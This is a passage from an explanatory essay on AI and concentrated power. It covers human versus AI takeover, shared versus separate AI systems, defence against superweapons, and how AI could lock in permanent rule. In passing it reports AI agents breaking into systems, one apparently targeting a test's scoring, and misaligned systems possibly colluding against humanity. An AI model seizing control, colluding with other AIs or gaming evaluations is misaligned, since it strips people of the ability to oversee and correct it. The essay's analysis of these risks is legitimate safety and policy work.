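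These studies all gave participants a little power over a few people, usually for about an hour, and the participants knew they would soon be ordinary students again. Herd can fairly say that this tells us little about a person with total and permanent security, but for the same reason he has no evidence that such a person would improve.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

Tom Davidson questions whether even a bad ruler would be better than having no human in control. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. He tentatively leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

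He starts with average behaviour. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while he found the AI models of early 2025 patient, honest and kind. He thinks training explains the difference. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can watch an AI far more closely than anyone can watch a child.

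But a successful takeover is evidence that the person or AI who carried it out isn't average. A human who seizes power is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If an AI seizes power, its developers must have failed to make it accept human control, and they may also have failed to give it good values.

This evidence could count more heavily against AI, because AI values are so much more uncertain. We know roughly how human values vary, and that most people like friendship, games and pleasure. A future AI might have better values than almost any person, or care about things that seem worthless to us. Suppose we score values on a scale where humans average 0 and AI systems average 1, so AI is better on average. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and AI scores have a standard deviation of 3. The results after a takeover depend on what leads to one:

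| | Average human score | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Those who take over, if everyone scoring below −1 does so | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Those who take over, if willingness to break rules leads to it | −0.5 | −0.4 |

In the second row, AI goes from better to worse, because its wider spread includes many more extremely bad scores. Davidson draws a graph with this shape but says a cut-off based on values isn't quite the right way to think about it. Whether someone seizes power depends more on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and respect the law than on what they ultimately want. A person or an AI could have good aims and still be willing to break every rule to achieve them.

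In the last row, takeovers come from those with unusually little respect for rules (more than one standard deviation below average), and this trait has a weak correlation of 0.3 with values. The AI is then slightly better than the human, but it would be worse if the correlation were above about 0.33. Nobody knows the real correlation, or whether it is the same for humans and AI.

Davidson has other reasons to fear a human ruler more than an AI. People can be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to enjoy anyone's suffering. A human ruler might also make terrible mistakes with threats and dangerous technology, though he could avoid these by following AI advice. But Davidson accepts part of Herd's argument, that many bad people behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already had everything might treat others better.

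Davidson is most cautious about future training. Companies increasingly train AI on tasks such as programming, which a computer can score automatically. This rewards drives like finishing on schedule and using resources well, which have little to do with kindness. An AI with such drives might use most of the universe for something people consider worthless, though he would still expect it to produce a lot of value by human standards.

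### Replies to Davidson

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, had discussed the same question years earlier at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the comments under *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, he wrote that after reading Davidson's arguments he thought a human takeover would be better on average, though with significant uncertainty.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy, because even an AI that took over would probably have fairly good values, but that such an AI could have almost any values if alignment is hard. He thought the gentle training methods behind early chatbots would have made alignment fairly easy, but that reinforcement learning would make it harder. He expected companies to rely on it much more, and they have since done so. The Hugging Face break-in, apparently aimed at a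 test's scoring system, looks more like the behaviour Hubinger feared than the kindness Davidson described.

Another commenter argued that good behaviour in training reveals little about a very capable AI's values. An AI that wanted power would behave well until it could take over, whatever its real aims, so training would reward good and bad aims equally. People who accept this already expect a powerful AI to have bad values, so a takeover wouldn't change their view of its values much.

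In another copy of the discussion, commenters also cited experiments on AI models. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In another game, communities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to help one another, while those of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating. These models are now very old and had no money to gain or lose. Like the studies of students, these experiments are weak evidence of how anyone would behave with the world at stake.

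The clearest difference between a takeover by one person and a takeover by AI may be the risk of extinction. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, but many of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction. Another replied that no human has had enough power to test this, since even Hitler needed many people's cooperation. The second commenter suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with machines he preferred.

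The first commenter answered that people mostly want things from other people, such as love, respect or fear, and so would keep others around. The reply was that AI companions might be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, and satisfy a ruler just as well. But a world with a few survivors could still recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

A human ruler's limited imagination might also help. One commenter suggested that a cruel dictator would make life terrible near him but have no strong views about distant galaxies, so most of the universe could still go well. Such a dictator would resemble Forethought's easygoers. Another commenter objected that a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible might take all the matter he could reach and use it to store energy for himself.

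### Is one better than none?

Davidson's comparison shows that it isn't safe to assume that more powerholders always mean a better future. Under that assumption, zero would be the worst number and one the next worst.

The answer depends partly on how we score a horrible outcome. Let a good future under one ruler be worth 1 and an empty universe be worth 0, and suppose that a horrible future is either as bad as the good one is good or ten times worse. Herd's range then gives these averages for a single ruler:

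| Chance of a horrible ruler | Horrible future worth −1 | Horrible future worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 |

In three of the four cases, one ruler is much better than an AI that kills everyone and leaves nothing of value, but in the fourth the ruler is worse. A commenter on Davidson's post also argues that extinction could be preferable to a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering. If an AI in control would create a fairly good future, worth 0.9 for example, it would be better than the human ruler in three of the four cases.

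In Forethought's model, if bodhisattvas are rare, a single random ruler achieves almost none of the possible value. Going from no human in control to one would therefore matter little compared with adding thousands more. How much difference the first person makes, and perhaps whether it is for the better, depends on what someone values and on the kind of AI that would otherwise be in charge.

Whether one person's control would be better than no human control also depends on what people would lose. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. Both reduce the number of powerholders to zero, but someone living under the dictator might reasonably prefer to take a chance on the AI.

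### What is wrong with a kind master?

These comparisons all concern how well a ruler would treat people. Philip Pettit, the philosopher whose view of unexercised power Bales follows, raises an objection that applies even if the ruler treats them perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free. The master may never interfere, but he could at any time, and the slave lives well only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks people are free only when nobody has such unchecked power over them.

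Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others. His example of power that isn't domination is a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Bales suggests that power may be illegitimate if its holder could use it against people's interests, or without responding to those interests at all. A world ruler with an obedient superintelligence could do both, and his subjects couldn't leave as a player can leave a team.

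The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that people should not want to live under even a friendly superintelligence. On this view, humanity would be dominated whether one human controlled the AI or none did. Putting ten people in control might not end the domination either. The ten could restrain one another, but the other eight billion people would still depend on what they decided. To end the domination, people would need some way to challenge and overrule whoever held power.

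People who judge arrangements by their results have several answers. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend a rival account of freedom, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. If a master will almost certainly leave someone alone, that person is nearly as free as someone without a master. On this account, having a master is usually bad because kind masters are rare, can change their minds and make people careful not to offend them.

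This answer is less reassuring over long periods. If a kind ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel, he has a 63% chance of doing so within a century. People who care only about results, too, therefore have strong reasons to want a check on the ruler, unless they are extremely confident he will stay kind.

Another answer is to accept that domination is bad but weigh it against other things. Pettit treats freedom from domination as something governments should promote, not as an absolute rule. Someone might accept a kind ruler if the only alternative were extinction, or a war that killed billions. Even then, the objection would give people a reason to limit the ruler's power as soon as they safely could.

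Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that no one can be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group could always band together against any individual, which leaves everyone at somebody's mercy. Pettit and Frank Lovett replied that scattered people who might someday unite don't yet have a shared will to impose. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence has a will and can impose it at once, so Simpson's objection is a weak defence of his power.

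The ruler could remove much of the domination by ordering the AI to obey courts or voters even when he disagreed with them. Herd thinks a secure ruler would be unlikely to bind himself to a fixed path, because he would be giving up freedom. He regards this as an advantage, since the ruler could keep learning and correct his mistakes. But the same freedom would let the ruler change how he treats everyone else.

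## Is it safer for many people to share one AI system or to have their own?

Seth Herd's main fear is a world in which many people each command a superintelligence. A million people could instead share one system and vote on what it does, and the dangers would then be nearly opposite:

| Event | One shared system | A million separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people want a massacre | The others outvote them | Each of the ten can try it alone |
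| 600,000 people want to oppress the other 400,000 | They have the votes to order it | The 400,000 have systems to resist with |
| A thief takes over one system | The thief controls everything | The thief controls one system in a million |

Sharing one AI system protects people against the rare individual who would use their own system to do harm, but it protects them less than separate systems would against a majority or whoever gains control of it. Which protection matters more depends largely on how much harm one person with an advanced system could do.

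### Can one person do enough harm?

Herd thinks AI that can improve itself and invent weapons is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb than an ordinary gun, which gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. It might invent viruses aimed at particular groups, nuclear weapons that someone could build in a basement, or tiny assassin drones. He doesn't expect a stable balance to form, because each side's abilities would keep changing and whoever struck first might win for good, which would favour the most vicious people.

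The more people have such a system, the better the defences must be. Suppose one owner in ten million tries to cause a global catastrophe each year, like the destroyers in Forethought's model. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, defences would have to hold each attempt's chance of success down to these levels:

| People with their own system | Attempts a year | Highest tolerable chance of success |
|---|---|---|
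| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 800 | 1 in 80,000 |

The alternative is to stop people from building the weapons, but Herd thinks this would take constant surveillance. As chips and manufacturing improve, a dangerous workshop could fit into a smaller space, perhaps underground or in orbit, so the surveillance would have to get closer. Whoever ran it would have the power that separate systems were supposed to spread. Herd sees the same problem in letting everyone have good AI while a few people keep better AI to police the rest, because a system strong enough to stop every superweapon could also crush any opposition. He allows that many parties might run the surveillance jointly, with encryption to prevent abuse, but he doesn't explain how.

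Herd's argument applies only to AI that could take over the world or create superweapons. Until such AI exists, he would like power to be widely spread, and he thinks today's freely available models probably make the world safer.

### Can defences keep up?

cousin_it, Herd's opponent in their written debate, replies that threatening the whole world gets harder as the world's technology improves. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can design a cure in another basement. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and government AI can stop a cyberattack. He expects ordinary people to use their own AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance, with mass destruction still out of reach.

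A commenter objected that weapons of mass destruction were once impossible to build and that technology keeps making them easier to build. cousin_it answered that building a nuclear bomb still takes a powerful country, and that powerful countries could kill a large share of humanity long before nuclear weapons existed, as the Mongols did. He conceded that somebody might invent a weapon that can be built in a basement and that no defence could stop, but he considered the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain.

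Defenders have to be able to stop every kind of weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. If AI makes ten kinds of superweapon possible, and defenders independently have a 90% chance of finding a way to stop each, they have only about a 35% chance of being able to stop all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that they can't stop at least one.

Defences also take time to install, and a developer can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. Governments might therefore have to restrict the most capable systems for a while even if defence would eventually win. Deterrence may not prevent attacks in the meantime, because it has worked among very few owners, such as the nine states with nuclear weapons. If each owner had a 0.1% chance a year of using a doomsday weapon regardless of retaliation, the yearly risk of at least one using it would be about 0.9%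 with nine owners and 63% with a thousand.

cousin_it also cites India, where famines killed many millions of people under British rule but stopped after independence. That is a good reason to give people power over those who govern them. But independence gave Indians votes in a common government, so the example supports shared control at least as well as it supports separate systems.

### Building defences on purpose

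Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose ones that don't give a central authority more power. Like Herd, he worries about spreading AI while attack remains easy. He expects that to end either in catastrophe or with somebody who offers everyone protection and then stays in charge permanently.

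Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) uses an engineered pandemic as an example. Better air filtering might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests that let infected people know to stay at home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. A measles patient infects about 15 people if nobody is immune. With all three measures, that would fall to about 0.8, and an outbreak would die out.

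That result holds only if nearly everyone has all three protections. If half of all contacts had none, each patient would still infect about eight people. Buterin adds that these measures wouldn't stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks defences against them are possible. His argument doesn't require perfect defences, because the risk that an attack will partly fail may deter the attacker. That risk could deter an AI or a government with a lot to lose, but not someone willing to die.

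Buterin is also optimistic about software. If everyone has AI that finds bugs, developers can fix bugs before release and leave attackers little to exploit. This only works if the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attackers', so he wants the technology to spread enough to keep a balance of power. But he doesn't support accelerating the most advanced AI just because its developer publishes it.

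Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that protecting every potential victim is sometimes impossible. Society catches murderers, for example, because it can't give everyone body armour. He fears that defenders would lose if their AI was six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the work of making AI safe to set a company back by more than three months.

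Others in the same discussion disagreed about the timing. Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag might be fine, because a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would build the defences beforehand. He pointed out that people had developed delusions after talking to chatbots, and nobody had prepared an AI to talk them out of them. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and share the gains, so having more systems helps only if some of them are aligned.

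### Does needing one another keep people decent?

Some people who favour spreading power compare a dominant AI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's novels, which offers mastery of the world and corrupts whoever uses it. In their view, people behave well partly because they are roughly equal in power and need one another's goodwill. A person or organisation that no longer needs anyone else escapes that pressure, and a very powerful organisation also attracts people who want to control it.

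This account of ordinary life is plausible, but it supports separate AI systems less than it seems to. People need one another because hardly anyone can grow all their own food, make their own medicine and defend their own home. If everyone had an AI that could do all three, they would need one another less, whereas people who shared a system would still need one another's votes.

A broader argument is that civilisation is more resilient when power is fragmented. An animal can survive the death of any one cell, and its immune system attacks cells that multiply at the expense of the rest. Food shops stayed stocked in the early COVID lockdowns because many people and firms adapted separately. Fragmentation makes a system somewhat less efficient, as spare computers and slow legislatures do, so people need to choose it deliberately.

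Whether a million separate AI systems would count as fragmented power depends on what each could do. If each could destroy civilisation, the world would have a million dangerous concentrations of power. The principle of fragmenting power therefore supports giving people their own AI only while that AI is too weak to destroy civilisation. Something would also have to stop rogue systems. A single AI given that job might become a danger itself, and a large group of AI systems would have to police its own members.

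### One national project or several?

The same disagreement arises over whether Western countries should merge their leading AI projects into one. Forethought, which leans against a merger, finds the effects on racing and security hard to predict.

If Western companies merged their AI projects, they would no longer race one another and so would have less reason to neglect safety. But competition also encourages companies to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research. A merger might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling chips, which would leave more time to pause later. China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans.

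A single project would have fewer places to break into but would be a more tempting target. If spies have a 10% chance of stealing the model from each of five projects, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. Merging the projects would lower the risk if the spies, trying harder, had a 30% chance of stealing from the single project, but would raise it if they had a 50% chance.

More projects also mean more chances for a disastrous mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of building a dangerously misaligned AI, five projects have a 23% chance of building at least one. This added risk matters less if the other projects could contain the misaligned AI. Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge projects, because the world might still be able to defend itself even if only one company solved alignment.

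Forethought's main worry is what the single project could do with its power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would work more closely with the US government and have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. The government could require it to let other companies adapt and resell its models, but the government could also repeal that rule. And if the project broke the rule by withholding its best model, it would not lose customers as a company in a competitive market would.

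### Who has access to the best AI today?

Most people now use advanced AI through companies that decide which requests to allow. These customers don't get a vote on how a shared system is run, and they don't have their own systems either. Open-weight models come closest to giving people separate control, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven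 months earlier.

The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese developers, and that American companies have made it harder to train rival models on American models' answers. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and the Chinese ones could now fall up to nine months behind.

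These lags are close to the ones that Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about. Defenders with the best open-weight model would be about three months behind by Raschka's measure, but more than six months behind in hacking by Barry's. A lag also matters more as progress speeds up. If AI research went ten times faster, 93 days would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

Access to open-weight models also depends on a few companies. @IT's *Over 60% of the AI models companies use are now Chinese* (2026, in Japanese) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that almost all the largest and most capable open-weight models came from China. Kimi K3 is too big to run on a home computer, and its developer released it under stricter licence terms than the previous version. In July, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models.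 235 companies soon backed a public letter against restricting open models.

Some developers give only vetted users access to the full hacking abilities of their closed models. Such limits can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack, closed models refused to help because of their safeguards, according to @IT. Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight GLM model instead. The incident supports Buterin's view that defenders need capable AI, though closed models could have served just as well if their developers had approved Hugging Face in advance.

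### Few systems, many people in charge

A middle position is to limit the most capable systems to a few and let many people decide what they do. Inspectors would have few systems to watch, and no small group could direct those systems alone. Everyone could still use a system privately to run a business or plan a holiday, within limits set by public vote, such as a ban on designing weapons. A legislature could set the systems' larger aims, or AI representatives could consult each voter and vote on their behalf.

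Several governments could also share a system. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea, and Forethought has discussed modelling such a project on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Each member's influence would depend heavily on the voting rules. If the United States held 51% of the votes and a simple majority decided everything, the other members would have no voting power.

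Kokotajlo also favours international control and compares it to the United Nations Security Council. A commenter replied that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its resolutions, so he thought a binding treaty was very unlikely without drastic reform.

The unsolved problem is getting the people who hold the system to share control of it. Suppose five equally advanced projects each value sole control at 100, losing at 0 and an equal say in a shared system at 40. Each has a 20% chance of winning a race, which makes racing worth 20, so all five would rather share. Once one project's chance of winning rises above 40%, it would rather race. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach early, before anyone has a clear lead. But whoever runs the shared system could still seize it, which would raise their outcome from 40 to 100. Forethought asked what would stop a central project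 from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

*d/acc* suggests a check that wouldn't depend on the project's goodwill. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a new permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured project. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. The bodies would have to be extremely reliable, because if each signed on time in 99% of weeks, the chance of getting through a year without an accidental shutdown would be only 21%.

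Weekly permissions would let outsiders stop a system, but not see what it was doing or choose its aims. Governments would also have to require the special chips before anyone had a decisive lead, and some governments may hope to control the leading system themselves. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety rules they pass.

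## When does control by a few become permanent?

Weekly permissions for AI chips would give outsiders a regular chance to stop whoever was in control. Without that chance, a group that held power for a few years might keep it for good. The length of a group's rule can therefore matter more than its size. If civilisation lasts another million years, ten people who rule for 20 years and then hand power to everyone exclude the rest of humanity for 0.002% of that time, while a thousand people who never hand it over exclude the rest for all of it. A short rule matters as much only if its effects last, for example because the ten kill everyone else or give away the galaxy before they leave.

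*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that AI could make control permanent. It defines a feature of society as locked in at a particular time if the feature's long-run form is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if it could still be changed. For example, a ruler who could resign on any day, but almost certainly never will, has locked in his rule.

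William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) builds on their paper and adds other ways for power and values to last. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### What has ended autocracies so far

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as the same one as long as its leaders come from the same group under the same basic rules. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an official from his inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics set up a different regime, which was also an autocracy.

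Control by a few has often outlasted the people who held it. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Autocracies have ended for several reasons, and AI might remove each of them:

| What ended the regime | Example | How AI might prevent it |
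|---|---|---|
| The leader died | Spain, 1975 | Medicine that stops ageing, or an AI copy of the leader |
| Part of the elite turned against it | Portugal, 1974 | AI systems that do the elite's work and obey the leader |
| The population revolted | Iran, 1979 | Machines in place of soldiers and workers who could refuse |
| A foreign army won | Uganda, 1979 | A technological lead that no rival can close |
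| People stopped believing in it | Soviet Union, late 1980s | Rulers who choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children |

A single technology could remove several threats to a dictator's rule at once. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, so he would not have had to worry about a successor or fear his officers. MacAskill also thinks a future dictator may need little surveillance if most of the population are AI systems designed to approve of the regime, since those systems would not want to rebel.

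Stead and Hobbs add dependence on technology to the list. If a society can't function without its AI systems, or the alternatives have disappeared, people might be unable to remove a ruler's systems even if they could reach the off switch.

### How an institution could keep its values

*AGI and Lock-in*, as MacAskill summarises it, describes a way to make control permanent without an immortal ruler. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution, and designs every military and police system to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building systems that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever later versions have learned something new, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of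 Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Storing the values is the easy part. Suppose there are 11 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and engineers compare all 11 once a year to repair any damaged ones. The original is in danger only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, which has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of happening. People have never been able to pass on their values so exactly. The calculation doesn't hold if a single bug or intruder can corrupt every copy at once.

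Loyal enforcement is harder. A perfect copy of a misaligned system is still misaligned, so the AGI must have the right goal from the start. It also has to apply the constitution to situations its drafters never imagined, and two faithful readings of the same text might lead to very different societies.

The regime must also be safe from outsiders. It could be safe if it dominated the world, or if holding territory were much easier than conquering it, which scholars of international relations call defence-dominance. Under defence-dominance, several powers could each keep their share forever. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space if a star system is easy to defend, because whoever claimed it first could hold it indefinitely. Two rival countries could also bind themselves with a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's armed AI systems would enforce it.

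### How low would the yearly risk have to be?

A small yearly chance of collapse adds up over a long period. If a regime has the same chance of ending every year, its prospects are:

| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | about 1 in a million | practically none |
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
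| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The top two rows are the annual failure rates that Geddes and colleagues measured for the most fragile and the most durable kinds of autocracy. Military regimes failed at about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. The 280 autocracies lasted 4,587 country-years in total, and some had not ended by 2010, so the overall failure rate can't have been much above 6% a year.

A regime has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years if its yearly risk of collapse is about 0.01%. The risk for a typical monarchy is 200 times higher than that, and for a typical military regime it is 1,300 times higher. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million, which is 200,000 times lower than the monarchies' rate. AI would therefore have to remove nearly every cause of collapse for a regime to last that long. If AI prevented 95% of collapses among monarchies,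 a typical monarchy would still have a yearly risk of 0.1% and would probably collapse within 1,000 years.

That is a demanding requirement, but someone who worries about lock-in only has to believe that AI might meet it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI cuts a regime's yearly risk to 0.001% and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 2%. The regime then has about a 10% chance of surviving 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the case where AI cuts the risk. The average risk is 1.8% a year, which would make survival for that long almost impossible if it applied in every case.

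The yearly risk could also fall over time. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to avoid falling back. In his example, the leaders of a world government can at first secure their power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on.

Whether this leads to permanent control depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If the leaders face a 10% risk in every period, however long it is, they have a 48% chance of lasting through the first seven periods, which cover 1,270 years. They have a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero over longer times. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. The first few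 decades could therefore decide whether control becomes permanent, long before anyone has the technology to rule for 1,000 years.

### Do more controllers make control easier to reverse?

Smaller ruling groups don't always last longer in autocracies, even though they have fewer members who might challenge the leader. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) distinguishes regimes where a group of senior officers can limit the dictator from those where one strongman rules alone. The first kind is unusually fragile. Officers care about keeping the armed forces united, so when an economic crisis or mass protest divides them, they often negotiate their withdrawal from government, and democracy usually follows. Strongmen more often hold on until an insurgency, uprising or invasion removes them, which rarely leads to democracy.

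That comparison suggests that sharing power makes control easier to reverse, but ruling parties, which also involve more people than a strongman's circle, suggest the opposite. The regimes of military rulers who later founded a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one, though part of this difference may arise because a regime that falls in its first year has no time to found a party. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party's bargaining position against its own dictator. Royal families and juntas are both small, but royal families last longest and juntas fall quickly, while parties are large and durable. A settled way of replacing the leader and resolving disputes therefore seems to matter more than size.

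The rule for changing the arrangement matters too. Suppose that each member of a ruling group has an independent 1% chance each year of wanting to give power back:

| Who can give power back | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|
| A single ruler | 1% |
| Any one of ten rulers | 9.6% |
| Six of ten rulers together | about 1 in 5 billion |

The last figure is too low for real people, who stay convinced for years and persuade one another. The same ten people can be much more or much less likely than a single ruler to reverse course, depending on how many of them have to agree. Requiring several members of a council to agree before it can authorise an abuse makes it safer, but if the same members must also agree to dissolve the council, they may never do so.

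Rulers' willingness to leave also depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personal dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. When the regime gave way to democracy, 80% of dominant-party leaders escaped these punishments, compared with only 36% of personal dictators. A sole ruler therefore has more to fear from stepping down than a party leader. A ruler who felt secure might step down more readily, but one whose AI guarantees his safety in office may not trust it to protect him once someone else controls it.

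### Number and reversibility are separate

An arrangement can involve few or many people, and others may or may not be able to reverse it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Others can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Few in control | Britain's war cabinet, whose leader lost the 1945 election | An immortal ruler with an obedient AI army |
| Many in control | A democracy that can amend its constitution | A constitution that most of humanity approved, which AI enforces and nobody can amend |

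The British electorate could remove the war cabinet's leader, but later generations could not correct a mistake in the permanent constitution. If most of the world's adults had voted on such a constitution in 1700, it might well have protected slavery. Someone who worried only about the number of people in control would still prefer the constitution to the war cabinet.

A large group could have sincere reasons for locking in its values. MacAskill points out that people who are confident in their values can see leaving them open to change as reckless, since fascists might take over later. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or human dignity, but Germans could still break that rule because its enforcement depends on judges, police and voters. An AGI could keep enforcing the rule even if every German came to disagree with it.

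Large numbers can also help by preventing a permanent arrangement from forming. A million powerholders with different values are less likely than ten allies to settle permanently on one constitution. They could still end up with a permanent division of power, in which each group defends its own territory and none can influence the others. Everyone would have some power, but what each group could do would depend mostly on what it held when the division was made.

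### Reasons to doubt that control would last

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky calls the lock-in argument one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history. He describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper fills in much of the missing detail, but it describes what would be possible with technology that nobody has built.

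History is ambiguous evidence about whether control could become permanent. Societies have always changed, which suggests they will keep changing, but MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He gives two reasons to expect less change in future. First, people have failed to control the distant future partly because they die, can't fix their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably follow their wishes, and AI might remove all three limits. Second, rulers would face fewer disruptions, because advanced technology would help them predict disasters and prevent rebellions, and new inventions would eventually run out. Both reasons depend on how far the technology develops and on whether the people who have it try to hold on to power.

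Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect on his values or give up power, though he thinks a person who never has to answer an opponent is less likely to do either. A religious ruler might even make himself permanently certain of his faith.

The technology might fail as well. No amount of testing in the near future could show that an AI-run institution has a yearly risk of failure of only 0.01%. If 100 such institutions each ran for 30 years without a failure, those 3,000 years of experience would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 0.1%. Confidence in a lower risk would have to come from theory. Companies can't yet keep their systems within authorised limits for a few months, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed. But a failure of the AI wouldn't necessarily return power to the public, because a system that stopped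 obeying its rulers might pursue its own aims just as persistently.

MacAskill thinks a rapid burst of AI progress would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because a small lead could grow quickly. If progress is slower, or spies and open-weight models let others catch up, several powers could remain. Past periods when defence was stronger than attack ended when someone invented a way to overcome defences such as castles or trenches. A stalemate between rivals might therefore last only until the next such invention, unless technology had advanced so far that there was little left to invent.

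Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more generally that permanence needs its own argument. Gradual disempowerment, for example, becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence, and evidence that they are delegating decisions to AI doesn't establish that. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to overrule the system, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

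A company chief who directs the only superintelligence has extremely concentrated power, but how long it lasts depends partly on whether employees can still shut the system down, whether a government can seize the data centres and whether a court's order would have any effect. These conditions can change while the number of powerholders stays the same, so control could become permanent without any change in a measure of concentration.

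### Keeping arrangements temporary

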